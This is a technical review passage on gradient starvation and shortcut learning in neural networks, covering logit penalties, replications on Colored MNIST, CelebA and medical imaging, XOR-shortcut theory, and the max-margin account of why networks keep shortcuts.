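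The penalty favours equal margins, so it should help when a strong feature is sometimes misleading. If colour in the linear model points to the wrong class in 5% of the pictures while shape is always right, the margin is $3w_c + w_s$ on ordinary pictures and $w_s - 3w_c$ on the contradicting ones. These are equal only if $w_c = 0$, so the penalty removes colour completely. With weight decay of $\kappa = 0.01$ on the average loss instead, colour would still supply 1.54 of a margin of 4.19 on the ordinary pictures.

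Now suppose that colour and shape always agree. Colour alone can then give every picture the same margin, so there are no differences in margin for the penalty to reduce. The two weights still grow in the ratio 3 to 1. If training starts from zero with $\mu = 0.01$, the margin ends at 3.36, of which shape contributes 0.34, the same one-tenth share as without the penalty.

The penalty pushes a network to use another feature only if the dominant one leaves the margins uneven. In that case, a flexible network could still equalise the margins by memorising the examples that contradict the dominant feature.

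### The original tests

All the experiments in *Gradient Starvation* used ordinary networks rather than the linearised ones assumed in the proofs. In the simplest, a network with 500 hidden units classified points from two interlocking crescents in the plane. When no straight line could separate the crescents, the network learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. When the points were shifted slightly so that a straight line could separate them, with a gap of 0.1, the network relied on horizontal position alone. Training for longer, weight decay, dropout, batch normalisation and the optimiser Adam did not restore the curved boundary, but the logit penalty did. This fits the equal-margin argument, because points lie at different distances from a straight boundary and so have different margins.

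The next test measured resistance to adversarial attack, in which a search procedure looks for a small change to an image's pixels that makes the network misclassify it. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the penalty raised a four-layer convolutional network's accuracy under attack from 30.1% to 67.7%. Accuracy on unaltered images stayed at about 93%. On the 100-class version, accuracy under attack rose from 14.3% to 24.9%. These large gains are only indirect evidence about starvation, because nobody planted a known feature in the images and it is therefore unclear what additional features the network learned. The penalty on the logits also changes the gradients that the attack follows, so part of the gain could come from making the search harder.

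Colored MNIST is more informative because the features are known. When the link between colour and label was reversed in the test data, the penalty raised accuracy from 23.7% to 68.4%, close to the 73.0% of a network trained on grey digits. Two competing methods reached 67.1% and 68.7%, but unlike the penalty, they needed to know which of the two environments each training example came from.

The penalised network still used colour. On blank images that carried only the reversed colour, it scored 9.4%, the same as the ordinary network. But it was less confident, and its predictions on these images had an entropy (a measure of uncertainty) of 0.41, against 0.00 for the ordinary network. When a digit was also present, its shape could outweigh the colour in the penalised network's predictions.

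It is less clear whether this counts as curing starvation. Colour predicts the label better than shape does in the training data, so the most accurate rule there is to follow colour whenever the two disagree. The penalised network scored only 70.0% on its training data, against about 85% for following colour alone. It gave shape more influence than the training data justify, which helped only because the test reversed the colours. The researchers also tuned the method on the test environment, as was usual for this benchmark, and switched the penalty on only at step 450 of 2,000. They say the result demonstrates control over which features a network learns. They add that ordinary overfitting begins at about step 450, so researchers might be able to choose when to start the penalty without looking at the test data.

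The CelebA task was to tell blond from dark hair in portraits. Blond men make up just 0.85% of the training images, so gender is a shortcut. The penalty raised a 50-layer residual network's accuracy on the worst-classified group from 40.4% to 83.2%. Group DRO, a method that requires gender labels during training, reached 87.8%.

This result came from a modified penalty, $\tfrac{\mu}{2}(f(x)-\gamma)^2$, which pulls the logits towards a target $\gamma$ instead of zero. Each hair colour had its own penalty strength $\mu$ and target $\gamma$, and the researchers tuned all four values for the best worst-group accuracy. Separate settings can also shift the balance between the classes. A network that predicts "blond" more often would do better on blond men even if it had learned no new feature, and the paper does not separate this effect from better use of hair features.

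### Replications and failures

The result on Colored MNIST depended heavily on the delayed start. Zhang, Lopez-Paz and Bottou (2022), in *Rich Feature Construction for the Optimization-Generalization Dilemma*, repeated the experiment with the penalty active from the first step and got 49.8% accuracy, no better than guessing. When they first trained the network for a period without the penalty, accuracy reached 65.5%, compared with 27.3% with no penalty and 72.1% for a network trained without colour. They too chose the settings by looking at the test results.

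This is some evidence against the idea that the penalty works by stopping colour from using up the gradient early on, because in that case starting the penalty early should work at least as well as starting it late. But the penalty may just have been too strong. This replication used penalty weights from 10 to 1,000, whereas the original used 0.00002. The two implementations may scale the penalty differently, but if they don't, the stronger penalty could have kept the logits too close to zero for the network to learn anything.

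Zhang and colleagues also started from a network that already classified by shape alone, having learned from digits without colour. Further training on the coloured digits with the penalty made it worse on the reversed test, as did the five other methods they tried. Fitting those data makes the network rely more on colour, and the penalty doesn't prevent this. A variant of the dataset in which shape is the better predictor gives a fairer test of starvation. There the penalty raised test accuracy from 71.7% to 81.9%. However, a separate procedure had already fixed the network's internal features and was designed to make them diverse, so the experiment shows only that the penalty can improve how a network weighs features it already has.

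Pohjonen, Stürenberg and colleagues (2022), in *Spectral decoupling for training transferable neural networks in medical imaging*, planted a shortcut in microscope images of prostate tissue. They cut 16 small squares out of 25% of the benign training images and 2.5% of the cancerous ones (described in the 2021 preprint). In the test set, all of the cancerous images and none of the benign ones had the squares. The simple penalty made no difference. The version with four tuned values raised accuracy from 75.2% to 83.7%, compared with 87.5% for networks trained on images that all had the squares. But the gain required extensive tuning on the test set, and small changes to the values reduced accuracy considerably.

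The simple penalty did help on real slides, and it helped more when the test images differed more from the training data. The gain was 0.35 percentage points on the most similar test set and 9.5 points on slides from a hospital in another country. Differences in tissue staining may explain much of the larger gain, because digitally matching the stain colours to the training images improved ordinary networks by 7.5 points.

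A test on detecting COVID-19 from chest X-rays supports the same conclusion. Pohjonen and colleagues enlarged the training set more than tenfold with X-rays from a single hospital, all from patients without the disease, so a network could identify most negative cases by recognising where the image came from. On outside data, the area under the ROC curve (the probability that the network ranks a random positive case above a random negative one) then fell by 0.065 with the penalty and 0.067 without it. The penalised networks still performed better overall, which the researchers attribute to general robustness against changes in the images, not to avoiding the shortcut.

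The clearest failure comes from Teney, Abbasnejad and colleagues (2021), in *Evading the Simplicity Bias*. They built each image from four blocks, one each from MNIST (handwritten digits), SVHN (house numbers), Fashion-MNIST (clothing) and CIFAR-10. In training, every block predicted the label. To find out which blocks a network used, they tested it on images where only one block predicted the label and the other three were random. The table gives the accuracy of the best of 32 networks on each test.

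| Training | Digits | House numbers | Clothing | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only this block predicts the label | 99.7% | 89.7% | 77.4% | 68.7% |
| All four predict it, no penalty | 99.7% | 50.0% | 51.2% | 50.1% |
| All four predict it, logit penalty | 99.1% | 49.8% | 50.7% | 49.9% |

The first row is the control, in which the same kind of network learns each block when the others are uninformative. When all four are informative, it learns only the digit, with or without the penalty. We would expect this from the linear model with colour and shape. The digit gives the correct label on every training example, and a flexible network can turn it into the same margin on all of them, so the penalty doesn't require the other blocks. Solutions that use those blocks do exist. Teney and colleagues found them by training many classifiers together and penalising them for responding to the same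 parts of the image.

The penalty had mixed results on more natural images. On photographs of activities in unusual places, such as climbing on ice when the training photographs showed rock climbing, average accuracy rose from 62.0% to 64.3% with the penalty. But penalties on the network's sensitivity to its input did almost as well, so the gain may have little to do with decoupling. On PACS, a benchmark where the test images are in a different artistic style from the training images, accuracy was 84.5% with and without the penalty.

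### Starvation as protection against overfitting

Pezeshki and colleagues conjecture, without testing it, that starvation can protect a network from overfitting when new data share the dominant feature, because the network never learns the weaker patterns that happen to fit the training set.

In the linearised model, the parameters must move a distance $z_j / s_j$ along feature $j$ to produce a response $z_j$, so fitting a weak feature takes a large change. Unlike weight decay, the logit penalty does not discourage such changes. Learning a weak feature helps if it is the shape of a digit, but if it is an accident of the training sample, the large parameter change can add noise to predictions on new data. The experiments show some signs of this harm. On CIFAR, penalties above the best value lowered accuracy on unaltered images, and on CelebA the average accuracy fell from 94.6% to 91.6% while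 accuracy on the worst group improved.

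## How long the suppression lasts in networks that learn their own features

The starvation proofs apply to linearised networks, which can only reweight the features that their random starting weights provide. An ordinary network also learns new features during training, so it is harder to predict what happens to a neglected one. The network might keep developing it, or the remaining gradient might be too weak to build it at all. LaBonte and Muthukumar analysed a two-layer network in which both layers learn. How long the suppression lasts there depends mainly on how many training examples contradict the shortcut.

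### An XOR core feature and a linear shortcut

In their task, an input consists of $d$ numbers, each +1 or −1. The label is +1 if the first two numbers differ and −1 if they are equal. This exclusive-or (XOR) rule is the core feature. The third number is the shortcut, which equals the label except on a share $\varepsilon$ of the examples. The remaining $d-3$ numbers are noise.

XOR is harder to learn than the shortcut because neither of its two inputs predicts the label on its own. The smallest ideal network for XOR has four hidden ReLU units, one for each combination of the two inputs, while the shortcut needs weight on only one input.

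Stochastic gradient descent uses fresh examples at every step, so the network cannot memorise the ones that contradict the shortcut. Each hidden unit has incoming weights and an output weight $a$ that connects it to the logit. The shortcut weight $w_{\text{short}}$ is the incoming weight on the third input. The core weight $w_{\text{core}}$ measures how closely the weights on the first two inputs match one of the patterns that XOR requires.

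### A head start for the shortcut

A unit's incoming weights start out random, each typically about $\sqrt d$ times smaller than the output weight. The gradient pushes the shortcut weight towards the sign of the output weight, in proportion to the output weight's size. In about half of the units the shortcut weight starts with the opposite sign, but it is so small that the gradient reverses it almost at once. After that, every active unit moves the logit towards the class the shortcut indicates.

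Both weights then grow exponentially. Write $\eta$ for the learning rate and $\theta_0$ for the starting size of the output weight. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, the changes per step are

$$\Delta w_{\text{short}} \approx \eta\,(w_{\text{short}} + \theta_0), \qquad \Delta w_{\text{core}} \lesssim \eta\left(w_{\text{core}} + \frac{\theta_0}{\sqrt d}\right).$$

The two weights grow at comparable rates, but the shortcut weight in effect starts from $\theta_0$ and the core weight from a value $\sqrt d$ times smaller. With 10,000 inputs, it is 100 times smaller. The gap arises because the first two inputs affect the core feature's gradient only when they determine whether a unit is active, and early in training the noise inputs usually determine that.

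As in the two-layer model of colour and shape, none of this is starvation yet, because all margins are still close to zero.

A wider network probably wouldn't change which features dominate early in training. Tsoy and Konstantinov (2024), in *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data*, studied two-layer networks with very small starting weights. They proved that the units that come to dominate the output form clusters around a few directions early in training. These directions depend on the training data but not on the number of units. On XOR-like data without a separate shortcut, the clustering becomes stronger late in training, so training longer doesn't by itself make a network's features more varied.

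### Suppression, and where the proof stops

Most of the training time falls in the next phase, when the shortcut weight is large enough to affect the margins. Examples that agree with the shortcut have a margin of about $+\gamma$ and contradicting examples about $-\gamma$, where $\gamma$ is roughly the average squared shortcut weight. The agreeing examples, a share $1-\varepsilon$ of the data, push the shortcut weight up with residual weight $1/(1+e^{\gamma})$. The contradicting ones push it down with residual weight $1/(1+e^{-\gamma})$. Together they give

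$$\Delta w_{\text{short}} \approx \eta\, w_{\text{short}} \left( \frac{1}{1+e^{\gamma}} - \varepsilon \right).$$

The shortcut therefore grows quickly at first and then slows down. LaBonte and Muthukumar prove an upper limit on the growth of the core weight. This limit shrinks roughly like $e^{-\gamma}$, so each additional unit of margin multiplies it by about 0.37. This is the same starvation described in the earlier sections, but in a network that learns its own features.

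Their theorem applies if $\varepsilon$ is much smaller than $1/\log d$. As the number of inputs grows, the network's accuracy after about $\log(d)/\eta$ steps approaches 100% on examples that agree with the shortcut and 0% on those that contradict it. In the proof, the margin has to keep rising until it reaches about $\log\log d$, where the residual weight is about $1/\log d$. The growth equation implies that if $\varepsilon$ were larger than this weight, the shortcut would stop growing before the margin got that high. A dataset with a fixed 1% of contradicting examples therefore falls outside the theorem once $d$ is large enough.

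The suppression is also milder than the word "exponential" suggests. Ignoring constants, a residual weight of $1/\log d$ is about one seventh for a thousand inputs and one fourteenth for a million. This reduction keeps the core weight small over the training period the proof covers, but it leaves plenty of gradient for further training.

The number of steps in the theorem comes from Margalit Glasgow's earlier proof that such a network can learn XOR in about $\log(d)/\eta$ steps when there is no shortcut. The two results aren't exactly comparable. With moderately small starting weights, LaBonte and Muthukumar's proof ends earlier by a factor of $\log\log d$. With much smaller weights, it covers the full number of steps, but they suggest in a footnote that such small weights also slow down XOR learning. Their simulations give a cleaner comparison because they include a run without the shortcut.

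### When some examples contradict the shortcut

If $\varepsilon$ stays fixed, the growth equation has a resting point. The shortcut stops growing when the residual weight of the agreeing examples has fallen to $\varepsilon$, at the margin

$$\gamma^* = \log\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}.$$

At this margin, the network's confidence in the class the shortcut indicates equals the shortcut's accuracy. If the shortcut is right 99% of the time, the network gives that class a probability of 99%. The 1% of examples that contradict the shortcut now pull on its weight as hard as all the others combined, because each has a residual of 0.99, while each agreeing example has a residual of only 0.01.

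The two groups pull the shortcut weight in opposite directions, but both pull the core weight in the same direction, because XOR gives the correct label on all of them. Their combined pull is

$$(1-\varepsilon)\,\varepsilon + \varepsilon\,(1-\varepsilon) = 2\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon).$$

Without a shortcut, the core feature's gradient would start at one half, so the core feature keeps a fraction $4\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)$ of its original gradient. *Complexity Matters* had already derived this factor in 2024. Half of the remaining gradient comes from the examples where the shortcut contradicts the label, however rare they are.

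To estimate when the core feature catches up, LaBonte and Muthukumar simplify the network to a single representative unit. Its output weight equals its shortcut weight, and both rest at $\sqrt{\gamma^*}$. The core weight then grows exponentially at the rate $2\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\gamma^*$. If it starts at $w_0$, it draws level with the shortcut weight after the time

$$t^* = \frac{\log(\sqrt{\gamma^*}/w_0)}{2\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\gamma^*},$$

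where time is again the number of steps multiplied by the step size. The table shows the result for $w_0 = 0.01$.

| Contradicting examples | Resting margin γ* | Gradient left for the core feature | Crossing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.20 | 36% | 13 |
| 1% | 4.60 | 4.0% | 59 |
| 0.1% | 6.91 | 0.40% | 404 |

At the learning rate of 0.05 that LaBonte and Muthukumar used in their smaller simulations, these times correspond to about 250, 1,200 and 8,100 steps. The formula gives the time elapsed after the shortcut has reached its resting point. Reaching that point takes roughly another 11 to 13 units of time if the shortcut weight also starts at 0.01. If the core weight starts ten times smaller, the three crossing times increase by 6, 25 and 167 units.

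In this model the suppression is a delay, and even a small share of contradicting examples eventually ends it. The simulations show the same recovery when that share is large enough. With 100 inputs and ten hidden units, the shortcut weights first rose and then fell, and several units began to learn XOR around step 500. A similar network with 50 units eventually classified both the agreeing and the contradicting examples perfectly. When the share of contradicting examples was small, they kept strongly negative margins throughout the run.

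### Whether one unit learns both features

The crossing time is an estimate because the proof gives only an upper limit on how fast the core weight grows, and the simplified model treats that limit as the actual growth rate. Proving that the core feature recovers would require a lower limit on that rate.

A more serious problem is that the model puts both features in the same unit. Learning the shortcut has already given this unit a large output weight, which speeds up the growth of the core weight. That is why the crossing time rises only 32-fold from the first row of the table to the last, although the remaining gradient falls 90-fold. In the simulations, however, units with large core weights had small shortcut weights, and vice versa. A unit that learns XOR separately doesn't benefit from the shortcut's large output weight.

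To estimate the effect roughly, suppose a separate unit learns the core feature and its output weight always equals its core weight. Its growth rate is then $2\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)$, without the factor $\gamma^*$, and the three crossing times become about 28, 270 and 2,800. Without a shortcut in the data, the same unit would grow from 0.01 to 1 in a time of about 10.

The two versions give opposite results when no example contradicts the shortcut. In the single-unit model, the core weight still overtakes the shortcut weight, but only after tens of millions of units of time. With separate units, both weights grow in proportion to their own size and to the same residual weight, so their ratio never changes and the core feature never catches up. The version with separate units looks more like the simulated networks, and in that version the core feature catches up only if some examples contradict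 the shortcut.

### Experiments with harder features

Qiu, Kuang and Goel had observed much of this behaviour in *Complexity Matters*, with features harder than XOR. In one set of tasks both features were parities (odd-or-even rules), as in Paren's experiments. Typically, the shortcut depended on four inputs and the core feature on ten. The networks had one hidden layer of 100 units and trained on an unlimited supply of fresh examples.

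Even a shortcut almost as complex as the core feature caused a substantial delay. Training time changed little until the shortcut agreed with the label on about 80% of the examples, and then rose steeply. The gradient factor $4\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)$ partly explains this. If training time were inversely proportional to the gradient, it would be 1.6 times as long at 80% agreement, 2.8 times at 90% and 25 times at 99%. The networks still learned the core feature perfectly at 99%, given enough fresh data. With a fixed set of 20,000 examples, many networks had learned the core feature poorly by the end of training.

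The hidden units again divided into two groups. Those that learned the shortcut early kept their large weights on its inputs, and the core feature later emerged in units that had not helped learn the shortcut. A network with three hidden layers divided the same way, and the units that learned the core feature in one layer took their input mainly from such units in the layer below. Because of this separation, retraining only the last layer can shift a network towards the core feature.

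Shortcut units rarely switch to the core feature, perhaps because the gradient on each of their core weights averages to zero over many examples. Qiu and colleagues prove this for ReLU units whose activation depends only on the shortcut inputs, assuming that the rest of the network responds equally strongly to the core feature on every input. They conclude that shortcut units use up capacity and that a small network might never learn the core feature, which would be trapping. But their argument shows only that units already devoted to the shortcut stay that way, not that a network runs out of free units.

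In another set of tasks, the network learned parts of both features at the same time instead of learning the shortcut first. Both features were staircases, which combine the first input, the product of the first two, the product of the first three, and so on. A network can learn such a rule step by step. This is a problem for remedies such as *Just Train Twice*, which stops a first network early and gives extra weight to the examples it misclassifies. On the harder staircase data, misclassification was a poor guide to which examples contradicted the shortcut.

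### Why the shortcut remains

A network can still keep the shortcut after it learns the core feature. In the experiments with strong correlations, the shortcut units kept most of their weight long after the network had learned the core feature, even with a penalty on large weights. When the shortcut agreed with the label on only about 60% of the examples, the network partly forgot it.

Qiu and colleagues explain the persistence with a loss for two separate margins. Let $m_c$ be the core feature's contribution to the margin and $m_s$ the shortcut's. Agreeing examples have margin $m_c + m_s$ and contradicting ones $m_c - m_s$, so the average loss is

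$$L = (1-\varepsilon)\log\left(1+e^{-(m_c+m_s)}\right) + \varepsilon\log\left(1+e^{-(m_c-m_s)}\right).$$

The best shortcut margin is $\gamma^*$ when the network has learned nothing about the core feature, and it falls towards $\gamma^*/2$ as the core margin grows. This limit comes from solving the equation, although the paper states that the margin falls to zero. With 1% contradicting examples, the best shortcut margin falls from 4.60 towards 2.30. At large core margins, both groups of examples have tiny residual weights, but the shortcut still raises the margin on the much larger group.

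This does little harm on data like the training set, because once the core margin exceeds about 2.64, it outweighs the best shortcut margin. But it keeps the network less confident on contradicting examples, and the network could still follow the shortcut on an input with an unusually weak core feature.

The reduced shortcut margin also speeds up the rest of core learning. The gradient for the core feature, as a fraction of its value in a network with the same core margin but no correlated shortcut, rises from $4\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)$ to the square root of that quantity. With 1% contradicting examples, it rises from 4% to 20%. The suppression is therefore strongest just after the network learns the shortcut, before it has made much progress on the core feature.

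### Syntax and semantics in transformers

Language models trained on code learn punctuation and keywords before they learn which earlier assignment a variable refers to. *Syntax vs. Semantics* (Zhao and Du, 2026) attributes this delay to gradient starvation but uses the term for two different mechanisms.

Their first argument concerns the curvature of the loss. Near a minimum, the loss is approximately quadratic, and the remaining error along a direction with curvature $h$ shrinks like $e^{-ht}$. If syntax corresponds to steep directions and variable references to flat ones, the model learns syntax first. But this is slow learning rather than starvation, because in a quadratic loss, progress along one of these directions doesn't change the gradient along another. The flat directions would be just as slow without the steep ones, except that steep directions limit how large a step training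 can take.

The curvature measurements have the same limitation. In Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a fully trained code model, a shift of size 0.2 raised the loss by about 1.4 along a syntactic direction and by less than 0.2 along a semantic one. This fits the claim that the semantic directions are flatter, but it doesn't show that syntactic features suppress semantic ones.

The argument about attention does involve competition, because learning to attend to one token can suppress the gradient for another. An attention head gives each earlier token a score and converts the scores into weights that sum to one. The gradient on a token's score is proportional to its current weight. If a punctuation mark has nearly all the weight and its score is 5 higher than the relevant variable's, the variable has a weight of about 0.7% and receives a correspondingly weak gradient.

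Suppression by small attention weights could be harder to reverse than suppression by cross-entropy. In cross-entropy, the residual weight is small only when the network already predicts the label well, so a contradicting example makes the gradient large again. An attention weight can be close to zero even when the prediction is badly wrong, and because it multiplies the error, a larger error barely increases the gradient. Other attention heads may not have this problem, so the model as a whole may still learn the suppressed feature.

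Zhao and Du tested whether learning syntax competes with learning semantics in a four-layer transformer trained on artificial programs. The model learned variable references sooner when they blocked gradient updates to the embeddings of syntactic tokens (their input vectors). It also learned them sooner when they removed the syntactic tokens from the programs, and more slowly when they added noise to the gradients of variable tokens. The curvature argument alone would not predict the benefit of blocking updates, so that benefit is some evidence that learning syntax interferes with learning semantics.

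It is weak evidence for the attention mechanism in particular. Blocking updates to embeddings changes more than attention, and programs without syntactic tokens are shorter and may be easier. All of these runs also used the same random seed. In Pythia-160M, a small language model with published training checkpoints, gradients began to align steadily with variable references only after about 20,000 of 143,000 steps. Slow learning would explain this delay equally well.

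Even if the attention mechanism is real, it differs from the competition between colour and shape, because punctuation and variable names are mostly the targets of different predictions, as are common and rare words.

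## The view that the final large-margin classifier is to blame

Puli and colleagues accept that networks tend to learn the shortcut first. But they argue that the core feature fails to catch up later because training approaches the max-margin classifier, not because the shortcut had an early lead.

### Why the starting point stops mattering

If we scale the weights $w$ of a linear model so that its smallest margin is 1, the max-margin classifier is the one with the smallest weights:

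$$\hat w = \arg\min_w \lVert w\rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad y_i\, w\cdot x_i \ge 1 \ \text{ for every example } i.$$

Soudry and colleagues proved that on separable data, gradient descent with a small fixed step size gives

$$w(t) = \hat w \log t + \rho(t),$$

where $t$ is the number of steps and the remainder $\rho(t)$ stays bounded for almost all datasets. The starting weights affect only the remainder, which becomes negligible as the first term grows.

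When an example's margin $m$ is large, its residual weight is close to $e^{-m}$, so an example with margin 10 has about 150 times the residual weight of one with margin 15. The gaps between margins widen as the classifier's weights grow, until only the examples with the smallest margin contribute. From then on, each step adds a positive combination of those examples to the classifier's weights, and the max-margin classifier is also such a combination.

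So in a linear model on separable data, one feature's early lead can at most delay the learning of others. Any dominance that survives unlimited training must already be present in $\hat w$, so it counts as under-weighting. Trapping cannot occur, because the loss goes to zero from every starting point.

### How long an early lead lasts

From now on, let $t$ be the number of steps times the step size. The loss falls in proportion to $1/t$, but the direction of the weights approaches its limit only at the rate $1/\log t$. Take the linear model with colour at strength 3 and shape at strength 1, both always right. Give shape a head start by setting its initial weight to 5 and colour's to 0, so that the model begins 99.3% confident from shape alone. Colour's contribution to the margin catches up with shape's at $t \approx 7{,}700$. In the limit shape supplies a tenth of the margin, but its share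 is still a fifth at $t \approx 3.5\times10^{18}$. Without the head start, the model reached 99% confidence at $t \approx 10$.

A shortcut can remain after training in the same way. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2020) describes data on which the max-margin classifier ignores the shortcut, but a classifier trained by gradient descent for a finite time still uses it. If colour in the linear model is wrong on 5% of the pictures and shape is always right, colour's contribution to the logit settles at 1.47, while shape's grows like $\log t$. On ordinary pictures, colour supplies 20% of the margin at $t = 1{,}000$, 10% at a million and 5% at a trillion. Shape outweighs colour from about $t = 22$, so a wrong colour mostly lowers the classifier's confidence rather than changing its answer.

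The slow rate depends on the fixed step size. In *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, Nacson, Savarese and colleagues (2018) improved it to $\log(t)/\sqrt t$ for linear models with an exponential loss by increasing the step size to compensate for the shrinking gradient. *Implicit bias of any algorithm* (2020) cites a later proof that reaches $1/t$. With such steps, an early lead would disappear much sooner.

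Soudry and colleagues saw a similar slow drift in a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10. Between epochs 400 and 4,000, the training error fell from 0.07% to zero and the validation error from 9.1% to 8.9%, while the norm of the weights rose from 20.3 to 27.5. But their theorem covers deep networks only in special cases, such as training a single layer after the ReLU units have stopped switching on and off. They note that a nonlinear network can have many equivalent max-margin solutions, so something else must determine which one training reaches.

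The starting point may therefore matter again in deep networks. Lim and colleagues trained an 18-layer residual network to tell cats from dogs, on images where the animals' colour was a shortcut to the right label 95% of the time. A network that started from random weights relied on colour, while one pretrained on ImageNet, which includes many cats and dogs, relied more on the animals themselves. The difference might disappear with longer training, though.

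### A task that the core feature solves alone

Puli and colleagues built a task to show that the max-margin classifier can be at fault. Each input consists of the correct label $y$, a shortcut of size $B = 10$ that agrees with the label on 90% of the examples, and Gaussian noise in the remaining dimensions. The shortcut is unnecessary because a classifier that puts weight only on $y$ gets every example right.

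They trained a linear model on 1,000 examples with 300 inputs each, then tested it on data where the shortcut was wrong 90% of the time. Training accuracy was 100%, but test accuracy was below 40%, and still below 50% after 50,000 epochs. The training loss had fallen to about $10^{-9}$, so the optimiser was not stuck at a poor fit. The model's accuracy was about 90% on new examples that agreed with the shortcut and about 30% on those that contradicted it. It had fit the training examples that contradicted the shortcut by memorising their noise.

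Memorising can be cheaper than using the core feature, because the max-margin classifier minimises the squared size of the weights. The core feature alone needs a weight of 1, for a cost of 1. The shortcut enters at strength $B$, so a weight of $1/B$ is enough to give the agreeing examples a margin of 1, but it pushes the $k$ contradicting examples to $-1$. To correct those, add to the noise weights a small multiple of each contradicting example's own noise. With $d$ inputs, an example's noise has a squared length of about $d$, so a multiple of $2/d$ raises its margin by 2. The total cost is roughly

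$$\frac{4k}{d} + \frac{1}{B^2}.$$

With a hundred inputs per contradicting example and $B = 10$, this comes to 0.05, a twentieth of the value for the core feature. Memorising the noise hardly changes the classifier's outputs on the other examples, because random vectors in many dimensions are nearly perpendicular.

Puli and colleagues prove that the max-margin classifier relies more on the shortcut than on the core feature when $k$ is below a tenth of the examples, $d$ is large enough compared with $k$, and $B$ is large enough. This can happen even when the model has fewer weights than training examples. Because the theorem involves no training steps, it supports under-weighting in its purest form.

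However, the theorem probably does not explain the paper's own experiment. With about 100 contradicting examples and 300 inputs, the estimate above is 1.34, which is more than the core feature requires. Gordon's inequality, a standard tool for problems with Gaussian data, gives a sharper estimate. At this size, the max-margin classifier should take about 0.99 of its unit margin from the core feature and give the shortcut less than 0.1. If so, the trained model was far from the max-margin direction, and its failure needs another explanation. Training may have been too short, or the optimiser may converge to a different classifier. The paper used AdamW, a variant of the optimiser Adam, for its runs with weight decay, and Soudry and colleagues give a small example in which Adam did not reach the max-margin classifier.

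The runs with weight decay used 800 inputs, and there the same estimate does narrowly favour the shortcut, at 0.61 against 0.57 for the core feature. A very weak penalty of $10^{-8}$ raised test accuracy to about 50%, and stronger penalties lowered it again. Puli and colleagues suggest that a tight limit on the weights favours the feature that produces the most margin per unit of weight. The same happens to shape in the linear model with weight decay.

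### Losses that even out the margins

If large margins are the problem, a loss that stops rewarding them should help. A model that uses only the core feature in this task gives every example the same margin. Puli and colleagues prove that no other linear model gives equal margins, provided there are fewer input dimensions than examples. Equal margins impose one equation per example, and a model that relies on random noise cannot satisfy them all.

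They tested four losses that fall as the margin grows up to some point and rise beyond it. One is the logit penalty from *Gradient Starvation*, and another adds a gentler penalty, $\mu\log(1+f(x)^2)$. A third, *σ-stitch*, follows cross-entropy up to a chosen margin and then mirrors it, so that any further increase raises the loss. The last, *σ-damp*, applies cross-entropy to a damped margin, $m/(1+e^{m/T})$, and is lowest at a margin of about $1.28\,T$. (The paper gives $0.278\,T$, which is the damped margin at that point.)

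On the linear task, these losses raised test accuracy to 100% or close to it, most of them within 5,000 epochs. A network with 200 hidden units also reached 100% with them, whereas ordinary training was still below 40% after 40,000 epochs.

The theory of starvation at the optimum doesn't explain this success. Puli and colleagues point out that it assumes examples are nearly perpendicular, while here two examples with the same label and shortcut overlap strongly. The separate proof about the logit penalty doesn't apply either, because a linear model with 300 weights cannot set 1,000 training logits independently.

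The researchers then used Waterbirds, CelebA and CivilComments. CivilComments is a set of online comments that a model must classify as toxic or not, with mentions of demographic groups as the shortcut. The table gives accuracy on the worst-classified group. The first figure in each cell is for settings chosen using group labels in the validation data, and the second is for settings chosen without them.

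| Training method | CelebA | Waterbirds | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cross-entropy | 72.8 / 57.5 | 70.8 / 69.1 | 60.1 / 60.7 |
| Just Train Twice | 75.2 / 53.3 | 71.7 / 71.7 | 69.9 / 53.4 |
| Correct-n-Contrast | 81.1 / 67.8 | 68.0 / 60.0 | 68.8 / 61.4 |
| Logit penalty | 81.4 / 70.3 | 80.5 / 78.7 | 69.9 / 67.8 |
| Logarithmic penalty | 82.8 / 74.2 | 78.2 / 77.9 | 68.4 / 66.8 |
| σ-damp | 79.4 / 70.8 | 78.6 / 74.8 | 69.6 / 65.6 |
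| σ-stitch | 81.1 / 76.7 | 75.9 / 74.5 | 67.8 / 66.0 |

*Correct-n-Contrast* and *Just Train Twice* both use a first network to estimate which examples contradict the shortcut, then use those estimates to train a second network. All four margin-control losses beat ordinary training on every dataset, and without group labels they also beat both two-stage methods.

These results are means over only two runs, and the standard deviation for ordinary training on CelebA was 9.4 points. The margin-control losses also had separate settings for each class, so part of the gain could come from shifting the balance between classes, as with the earlier CelebA result for the logit penalty.

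The gains also don't clearly show whether the final classifier or the course of training is to blame. On CelebA, changing only the learning rate and weight decay moved the worst-group accuracy of ordinary training by more than 20 points. The best network came from epoch 13 and had a loss of about 0.4 on both agreeing and contradicting examples. Puli and colleagues conclude that these settings kept the margins under control. But a loss of 0.4 corresponds to a residual weight of about a third, so plenty of gradient remained, and the starvation account would also predict a good result.

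### When the core feature is noisy

Lim and colleagues dispute that large margins are the only problem. They analyse a linear model trained with squared error, which rewards no margin beyond its target. Their data form clusters, most of them tied to the shortcut, and the examples scatter around each cluster's centre. If the centres are perpendicular, the best weight along the direction of cluster $j$ has the size

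$$|w_j| = \frac{p_j c_j}{\sigma^2 + p_j c_j^2},$$

where $p_j$ is the cluster's share of the data, $c_j$ the distance of its centre from the origin, and $\sigma^2$ the average variance within clusters. Take two large clusters with 47.5% of the data each and two small ones with 2.5% each, all at distance 1. Without scatter, all four weights are 1. With a variance of 1, the large clusters get a weight of 0.32 and the small ones 0.024.

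The scatter has this effect because it adds $\sigma^2\lVert w\rVert^2$ to the average squared error, as weight decay would. A weight along a rare direction is penalized as much as an equal weight along a common direction but improves fewer predictions. The result is again under-weighting. It is a property of the best solution for the data distribution, so it does not depend on the starting point or the order of learning. Large clusters also produce the large eigenvalues of the neural tangent kernel that make a pattern quick to learn. The same feature is therefore learned early and dominates, but learning it early does not cause it to dominate.

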